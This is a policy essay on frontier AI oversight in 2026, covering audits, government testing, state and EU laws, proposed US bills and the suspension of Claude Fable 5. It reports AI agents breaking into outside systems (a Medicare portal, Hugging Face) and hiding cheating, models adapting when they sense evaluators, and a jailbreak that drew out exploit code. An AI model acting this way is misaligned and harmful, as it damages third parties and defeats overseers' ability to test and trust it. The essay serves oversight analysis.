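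Developers can already do all four. Testing deliberately altered models would be the most expensive and might be a heavy burden for a small company or a university, so a regulator could require it only above a capability threshold and pay for shared testing facilities. Safeguards that reliably withstand retraining still need research. Until they exist, developers should decide whether to publish a highly capable model based on what it could do with its safeguards removed. If it would be unacceptably dangerous, it should stay closed, even though this gives its developer more power and deprives many harmless users of something useful.

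## Independent audits and government testing

A developer may be wrong when it says that its test network is offline or that its safeguards stop 99.5% of attacks, and it has a commercial reason not to check closely. For now, developers mostly evaluate their own systems. According to *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, they ran 68% of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards.

### What an outside check can examine

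People use the word "audit" for checks of quite different things.

| Subject of the check | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's abilities | What harm could it help someone do? | UK AISI's cyber evaluations |
| The safeguards | How hard are they to defeat? | FAR.AI's estimates of what an attacker would have to spend |
| Compliance | Did the company follow its own framework? | The outside review that Anthropic promises roughly once a year |
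| The framework itself | Would following it keep the risk acceptable? | SaferAI's scores, in part |

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm developers' claims about dangerous abilities and safeguards. Legislators have focused more on compliance. Neither kind of check establishes whether a developer's safety framework is adequate, and a company with a weak framework can still pass a compliance audit.

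A developer can pass an audit with a scoring rule that may underestimate its model. When GPT-6 Astra refuses a dangerous task in a capability test, nobody can tell from the refusal whether it could have done the task. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that OpenAI counts such refusals as successes, because it would rather overestimate the model than underestimate it. Suppose another developer counts them as failures. Its model completes 50 of 100 tasks, refuses 30 and fails 20, and its framework requires stronger safeguards at a score of 60. The model would score 80 under OpenAI's rule but scores 50 under the developer's own, so the developer releases it without the stronger safeguards. An auditor who checks that the company ran the tests, applied its scoring rule and told its board will find nothing wrong, even though a user who gets past the refusals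 may have a model that can do 80 of the tasks.

Compliance audits can make the more careful company look worse. Anthropic broke a rule by running evaluations late, while OpenAI's framework set no such deadline. Martino Lena proposes that regulators publish a list of the points where developers make judgement calls like these, and that developers explain each choice. Regulators could then compare companies without setting every standard themselves.

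### How deep a check can go

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out the options for placing outside evaluators inside a company. The options are given as ranges, and the two ends of each range can be used as a rough scale of how deep an assessment goes.

| Feature | Light check | Deep check |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Queries to the model from outside | The same systems, staff and documents as the company's own risk assessors |
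| Length | A fixed period | Continuous |
| Timing | When the developer chooses | Unannounced, when the evaluator chooses |
| Publication | Nothing | A detailed report |
| Serious findings | No set procedure | A government body hears of them |

An audit can be thorough in one respect and limited in another. In March 2026, one METR employee had deep access inside Anthropic but only three weeks to attack part of its monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or directly reach the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

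### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

Harvard researchers looked for evidence of this in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026). They collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, which contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings that came from tests of an identifiable model or developer and might point to a credible hazard under developers' own frameworks. Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

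The researchers then searched for a public response to each of the 179. They counted a response if the company had documented a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. For 154 findings, or 86%, they found no such response. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

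The 86% is not the share of problems that companies ignored. A company that quietly fixed a flaw looks the same in this study as one that did nothing, and companies have some reason to be quiet, since announcing a repair can tell attackers what was broken. If companies had silently fixed half of the 154, the true rate of response would be 57% instead of 14%. The researchers themselves conclude only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses. Even so, outsiders usually cannot find out whether a warning had any effect, which is a good argument for requiring companies to reply. (Stephen Casper, the study's first author, also co-wrote *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, so the two works are not independent arguments for more formal oversight.)

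### What a useful audit needs

Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American, September 2026) that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. He quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In Chiodo's experience, auditors mainly need access to people, and having a million documents helps them no more than having none. Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, and requiring the developer to explain any refusal.

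Auditors with good access to a model may still get a slightly false picture of it. Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied what they were told about the user, and found small effects on average. When the user was presented as an employee of an AI company, answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes wrote that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the adaptation harder to spot. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples do not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both samples and deliberate tests.

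An audit also has to come early enough to affect a decision. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed US framework for compulsory government testing before release, because the testers could not block a release and the developer could go ahead if they missed their deadline. The test would then constrain developers only if the testers had enough staff to finish it on time. A few weeks is not long for this work, since METR's employee needed three weeks to examine part of one company's monitoring.

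Staff are also scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, since otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Methods also go out of date. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, so auditors can learn little from them about an agent that can spend hours using software tools.

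An auditor who relies on the developer for money, or for permission to audit again, has a reason to be lenient. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, reserves the term "third-party" for independent evaluators and calls contracted ones "second-party". Many audits described as third-party would not meet that definition. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* reports that developers fund some of the outside organisations that evaluate them. Much of the other money comes from a small group of charities, companies and governments, so an evaluator that refuses developers' money may still depend on very few funders.

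Freedom to publish is harder to settle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September that embedded evaluators could publish their findings, but reserved the right to redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. He ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any such reservation defeats the purpose. That seems too strict, because a report that explains how to bypass a safeguard should not go online in full. Charnock and colleagues propose a better arrangement, in which the evaluator keeps editorial control and tells readers whether the redactions matter to the conclusions.

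Finally, a bad finding has to lead to action. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a procedure in which the company would document what it had done and why, and send this to the auditor and to the body that oversees auditors. The auditor would then test again to check that the correction worked in the settings where people use the system and had not caused related faults. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report. This would fill much of the gap that the Belfer researchers found, because there would be a record of how the company responded to each warning.

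### Financial auditors and resident inspectors

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against standards the company did not write, whereas AI auditors often have only the developer's own framework to check against. A well-known weakness of financial auditing is that the company pays its auditor. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years while earning large fees from it, and both firms collapsed in the scandal that followed.

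Resident inspectors avoid that problem. US regulators keep their own staff on site at nuclear plants and large banks. The regulator chooses the inspectors and can order changes, and the company cannot dismiss them. Because they are there all year, they also see ordinary working days, not just a week the company has prepared for. They can still grow too close to the people they inspect, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector may stay at the same plant.

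METR had access like a resident inspector's when it visited Anthropic and OpenAI, but it lacked an inspector's authority. Both companies had invited METR and could have refused.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, follows the accountants' model. It is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement applies to companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

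Each year the developer must hire an auditor with demonstrated competence, including access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

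The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The report lists the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and their methods, and the lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a far smaller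 share for the leading developers.

The rules on financial interests are sensible, but the developer still picks the auditor, who may hope for the same contract next year. Illinois could fix this fairly easily because the Act already allows the state agency to charge large developers for its own costs. Legislators could let the agency collect the audit fees too and assign the auditors. They could also require that it receive the full report, since officials with only a redacted copy may be unable to tell whether the missing passages matter.

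A larger limitation is that the audit mainly checks compliance. The Act requires each developer to set its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, so the company that counted refusals as failures could pass. The timetable is also slow. Anthropic introduced four Mythos models between April and November 2026, and one annual audit would have had to cover them all. The audit requirement also takes effect about a year after the earliest date at which Anthropic expects AI to automate top research teams.

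The delay does leave time to find auditors. Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to be available at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may have no formal audit experience. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before the law requires one.

### The White House deadline

The Trump administration has set a much earlier date, though for a looser commitment. In September 2026 it signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, and agreed on dates.

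The companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same date, they will announce a process for introducing internal controls meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

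Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and include no date by which the auditors must finish. The deadlines are also in an odd order, since the companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to check. "Monitor model safety" could mean testing a model's abilities, attacking its safeguards or reading the company's paperwork. A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract for a very narrow audit. But if some companies agree to broad audits, the auditors will gain a year of practice before the Illinois duty begins.

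### Testing by government institutes

Government testers do not need developers' money, but they often need developers' permission to test a model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's evaluation team, built up since November 2023, as one of the largest in the world. Yet Martino Lena writes that Anthropic did not give the institute pre-release access to Claude Mythos 5.1, only days before Amodei committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. The institute did test a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. A tester is in a weak position to insist on anything if a company can leave it out of one release and readmit it for the next.

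The institute's US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order allowing the federal government to examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Newsday reports that developers can choose whether to take part, and Tom's Hardware reports that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. Participation may be less voluntary in practice, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June suggests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford also write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

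Politicians can pressure government testers, just as developers can pressure private ones. CAISI staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, an arrangement that has raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. A government might press testers to clear a favoured company's model quickly or to hold back a disfavoured company's. If the testing rules are secret, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether this has happened.

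### Hungary's proposal for EU teams

In October 2026, Hungary published an informal discussion paper that includes a proposal for a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. The experts could work inside AI companies during development and testing, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop work on a dangerous model. Hungary's science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted the idea in Brussels on 1 December (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*). He noted that Amodei had made similar suggestions but said that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough.

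FAST differs from Amodei's offer mainly in its power to stop development, which would make it much more like a nuclear inspectorate than like METR's visits. That power is also the hardest part to put into practice, because most frontier developers train their models outside the EU and could refuse to admit European officials. The EU's AI Office can already demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, so a more modest version of FAST could start by carrying out those evaluations on site. Compulsory checks have some political support. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI in September, though this was not an endorsement of Hungary's plan.

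### Captured auditors and leaked secrets

Developers have good reason to be careful about whom they give access to, because an evaluator with an employee's access may see research plans and valuable training techniques. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 experts and developed a matrix relating types of access to their risks. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work can be safer than remote work, because the company can apply physical security controls. They suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated projects, limiting what they take out of the building and using contractual cooling-off periods.

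Some of these protections make an audit less independent. An evaluator who works under supervision and cannot take notes may see only what the company is comfortable showing. Working on site also encourages friendships with staff. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people they like. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

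Capture of auditors is probably a greater danger to the public than leaks. A leak mostly hurts the developer, unless it involves weights or dangerous techniques, and a few vetted evaluators add little to the risk that employees already pose. A captured auditor produces a reassuring report that looks just like an honest one. Developers should therefore have a say in where evaluators work and what they may take out of the building, but not in who is chosen. A regulator could choose and pay the evaluators, move them between companies every year or two, and send a second team to repeat a sample of their tests, which would give them less reason to be lenient.

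## What laws require now and what proposed laws would add

An auditor needs rules to check a developer against, even when a regulator chooses and pays the auditor. Four laws now supply some: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They make some of companies' earlier promises legally binding, but mostly let each company decide how safe its models have to be.

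### The legal minimum

The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one accepted way to comply. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 as the first US law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final amendments in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

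| Question | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California |
| Must the company publish a safety framework? | It must give one to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where necessary | Yes | Yes |
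| Must its models reach a set level of safety? | It must reduce systemic risks, but sets its own criteria for acceptable risk | No | No |
| Is internal use covered? | Partly, for models headed for the EU market | Yes, in the framework and in regular summaries to the state | Yes, in the framework |
| How fast must it report incidents? | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
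| What is the highest fine? | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can the authority stop a model? | Yes, the Commission can have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled | No express power | No express power |

California's and New York's laws require identical frameworks and share a definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's regulator may have more influence than California's, though. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further rules. A new office in that department will run the scheme, and large developers will pay for it.

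Illinois's SB 315 also lets each developer set the thresholds, but it adds a requirement for an annual outside audit. Its fines for skipping an audit match New York's maximum fines.

For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. The company earns $1 million in less than an hour. A leading developer would probably obey the state laws anyway to avoid a public lawsuit, but the fine alone gives it little reason to delay a valuable release.

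These laws will also start to miss dangerous models, because they all identify them by training computation, and developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. If the computation needed kept halving every eight months, as it did between 2012 and 2023, then in about 27 months a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with a tenth of the computation. That model would be far below the American threshold and right at the European one. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

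### Obeying a framework the company wrote

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in a framework how it sets capability thresholds, tests for them, applies safeguards and secures its model weights, and then to follow that framework. Lapses like Anthropic's late evaluations or xAI's missing model card could now lead to a fine if the company's framework included the broken promise.

The law holds each developer to its own framework, so two developers with equally dangerous models can differ in whether they comply. If both developers' safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse, but one framework requires 99% and the other requires 80%, only the developer with the 99% requirement has broken the law. That developer could avoid a future violation by lowering its requirement, because the law lets a company loosen its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30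 days.

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, but it sets no limit on the probability of such harm. Lawmakers seem to have known that publication would not be enough, because their statement of intent adds that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but they did not make due care an enforceable duty.

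California and New York both considered limiting the risk a model may pose. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms and to be able to shut a model down. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill, she complained that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and the amendments replaced much of it with California's approach. She had a point about specificity, because a developer cannot easily tell in advance what a court will find unreasonable when no accepted risk limit exists. The amendments solved that problem by removing the limit, although they could have required the regulator to define one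 instead.

The EU's AI Act obliges developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Under the Code of Practice, they are not to go ahead when a risk is unacceptable by criteria they write themselves. The AI Office can challenge those criteria, and the Commission can act against a model it considers too dangerous. That makes the EU rules closer to a safety standard than anything in force in the United States, though nobody yet knows how strictly officials will interpret them.

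### The deadlines and the break-ins of 2026

OpenAI's security team had documented its agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal by 12 August 2026, and the company wrote to the agency responsible on 10 September. Counting from 12 August, New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen on 15 August and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August. Under either deadline, it seems OpenAI would have disclosed the break-in weeks earlier.

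The break-in may not count as a reportable incident under the state laws, because most of their categories require death, injury or a realised catastrophe. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls. Under New York's version, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the deception must happen outside an evaluation and in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare agent hurt nobody, and nothing made public suggests that it deceived OpenAI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face come closer to meeting the exception because they hid their cheating, but they did so during a test.

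The Code of Practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, and as few as two when critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. It would suit these cases better, but it applies to models bound for the EU market. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. All these reports also go to a government body, so a California agency that learned of a security flaw in an Australian website would still have to pass the warning on.

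A better rule would cover any unauthorised access to an outside system, whatever the harm, and require notice to the victim as well as the regulator. It should apply to models in testing. Mackenzie Arnold, US policy director at LawAI, a research institute on AI law, made a similar case, calling for mandatory reporting with the power to investigate, more visibility into internal use and a government response planned before the next major incident. A developer may not know on the third day whether an intrusion was serious, so the first notice could be two lines long, with details to follow.

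### The case for collecting evidence first

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, defends the approach California took in SB 53. Lawmakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies hold most of the expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the results, while public bodies gain ways to check them.

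The history of company frameworks gives this argument some support. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but later the company decided this was a mistake. If a legislature had written that trigger into a statute in 2023, developers might still be spending time on it. A regulator can also learn by comparing companies' methods before choosing one.

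Singer and colleagues want California to build on SB 53 by strengthening the system for evaluating and assessing models, making sure the state gets enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research and could then improve very quickly. They also point to decisions that officials must make now, such as how detailed a framework has to be, since a short, vague one would not provide useful evidence.

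The "trust but verify" approach currently relies much more on trust than on verification. SB 53 does not require audits, and California cannot hold back a model even if the evidence is alarming. The approach also assumes that lawmakers will have time to learn before they legislate, but New York's new office will not publish its first annual report until 2028. It makes sense to gather evidence before choosing permanent rules, but the state needs some temporary power to act in the meantime.

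(Several contributors have changed jobs since working on the Carnegie report. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is now at Anthropic, an adviser is at OpenAI, and another writer is at the Californian office that receives incident reports.)

### Ten gaps in British law

Britain has one of the best government teams for testing AI models, but no frontier AI law for that team to enforce. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The laws above already address several of them at least partly.

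| Gap the committee found | Where one of the four laws addresses it |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | Nowhere; developers set their own |
| No legal power to demand access to models | EU |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Illinois from 2028; EU in part |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | California and New York, through the company's own framework |
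| No proof of safety before release | EU in part, through a report to the AI Office |
| No mandatory incident reporting | EU, California and New York |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | EU |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | No special rule for publishing weights |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Nowhere |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | EU and California |

The committee's first gap matters most because several of the others depend on it. An official with the power to stop a model needs to know what level of risk justifies stopping it, and a developer asked for proof of safety needs to know how much proof is enough. The committee thinks the government, answerable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. At present, a developer has no obligation to act if the AI Security Institute's assessment of a model differs from its own.

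The committee suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. British employers already have a similar duty to do what is reasonably practicable to protect their workers. Unlike a list of banned abilities, such a duty covers dangers that legislators did not foresee. But courts usually work out what it means after somebody has been hurt. The committee therefore proposes combining it with digital rights, rules for known risks, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

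Enforcement would be hard because American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, and Britain has limited power over a company that trains its models elsewhere. Britain could refuse such a company access to British customers, but that would do nothing about a model whose weights anyone can download.

The Medicare break-in gave Australia a more immediate reason to legislate, and its government plans to do so in 2027. The government's main complaint was that OpenAI took too long to warn the victim, which a duty to warn would address. Preventing the break-in would have required a separate duty to contain or monitor agents that do ordinary research on the internet. As in Britain, the law would have to apply to a company whose models and staff are mostly abroad.

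### Three proposals in Congress

Hashim and colleagues compare three proposals for a federal law that were before the US Congress in early December 2026. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much a developer would have to prove and to whom.

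**The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. It would rely on independent verification organisations to examine models and would set no binding federal safety standards. The government could block a model it found dangerous, but developers would have no fixed threshold for what counts as dangerous.

**The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer would have to wait until officials were satisfied, whereas under a power to block, it could release the model unless officials acted in time. Like FRONTIER, the bill would leave testing to independent organisations.

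**The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, is the strongest proposal. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Of the laws and proposals here, only this one would directly address the speed of progress. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities or how many resources go into developing them. It could also require a given level of human oversight and in effect forbid fully automated AI research.

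The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under ordinary negligence law, a company in Hugging Face's position would usually have to prove that OpenAI had been careless, using evidence that OpenAI mostly holds. A rule that made developers liable for their agents' actions would remove the need to prove carelessness and give every developer a financial reason to check its test networks. Liability works less well for catastrophes. A company worth $1 billion cannot pay for a $50 billion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the disaster. Compulsory insurance could help, but no insurer has the loss records to price the worst risks.

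Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, the standards would not apply until the middle of 2028. The power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately, which is sensible. But until the standards applied, the Secretary would have to decide whether to stop a model without the standards meant to guide that decision. The United States has already tried a similar approach.

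### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the order on voluntary testing. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China, but never on this scale. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either of two models, including its own foreign employees in the United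 States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the legal basis and why it is open to doubt. The Commerce Department's letter relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence, but that regulation is tied to particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered every foreigner. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many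 lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

The department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The company also reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including a much smaller one of its own, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reached a similar view after reading an analysis of Amazon's research. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*,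 reports that Stamos found no risk that other public models did not already present.

The episode shows that a government can cut off worldwide access to a leading model within hours. On the public evidence, the government used that power in response to a weakness that gave attackers little they did not already have. For four days, approved organisations could use the more dangerous model while the public could not use the safer one. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the department's concern about foreign users.

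Export law was also poorly suited to the danger. It could keep a model from a Canadian programmer without keeping it from a criminal in Ohio, and it would not help if an agent escaped from a test run by American staff.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 customers at the government's request, but said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Later that month, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun to choose which organisations could use new models early. A White House official denied that the White House gives approvals. But on the day the Fable controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written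 that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

The administration had still not published its testing framework by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Developers therefore face something like a licence whose requirements they cannot look up.

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The authority published its order and a list of what the company had to fix, and OpenAI restored the service after making changes. The case concerned privacy, which is easier to write rules for than catastrophic risk, but it shows that a regulator can halt an AI product while explaining publicly why it did so and what the company must change to resume service.

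### What a power to halt should contain

Many of the administration's critics do not want to abolish the power to restrict AI models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic, which lost access to its own product, supports a power to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

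Part of the technical test could come from a scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to judge how serious a jailbreak is. The scale measures how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do to use it, and how easily others could find it. The flaw in Fable 5 would apparently have scored very low on the first criterion. A regulator should not simply adopt a scale written by the companies it regulates, but it could set its own cut-offs and publish them. Officials ordering a halt to a model could then state which cut-off it had crossed. The order could expire after a few weeks unless they renewed it, and a judge could review it quickly.

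A scale for jailbreaks would not help with the dangers that became known in the summer of 2026, because an agent needs no jailbreak to break out of a test. The power would therefore also have to cover training runs and internal use.

### Cost, innovation and competence

The existing laws cost the companies they cover little. A developer with $500 million in revenue can afford to write a framework and report incidents, and most of the leading developers were already doing much of this. Requiring approval before release would be a greater burden because it would delay customers' access to new models. A 30-day review would not necessarily reduce the number of models a company releases, since it can develop the next one during the wait, but a hospital or software team that could have used a better model would have to go without it for a month.

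Whether a review is worth the delay depends on the model. As an illustration, if a month's delay costs society $300 million and the disaster would cost $10 billion, the review is worthwhile only if it has more than a 3% chance of preventing the disaster. Few reviews of ordinary models would meet that test. A review of a model that can attack well-defended systems without human help might, particularly as the damage could be far above $10 billion. This is a reason to require approval only for models near the highest capability thresholds.

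Opponents also warn about China. Stamos said that if the administration wanted to beat China, suspending Fable 5 was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do". Defenders lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software, while Chinese developers went on publishing models that anyone could use. This objection is strong when a model's abilities are already widely available, but weaker when the model is well ahead of all others, because a short delay then gives companies time to repair their systems before a new kind of attack becomes available. The Commons committee says that people will not adopt AI they do not trust. It cites estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argues that recent incidents put such gains at risk. However, the estimates concern AI in general and do not show how much of the gain depends on regulation.

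The objection about competence has the most evidence behind it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published while Fable 5 was still offline, complains that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. American agencies usually have to publish a draft rule, consider comments and then defend the result in court, which can take years. By the time a rule about one generation of models was final, developers would be several generations ahead.

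The companies are not much better placed, however, as OpenAI's late choice of safeguards for Astra and Anthropic's unquantified "low" rating suggest. If nobody can say what makes a model safe enough, that is a poor reason to leave the decision to the company that profits from releasing it. A legislature could address slow rulemaking by letting the regulator change technical thresholds quickly, subject to later review. It could also bring in outside expertise through independent verifiers, as FRONTIER and MONITOR would.

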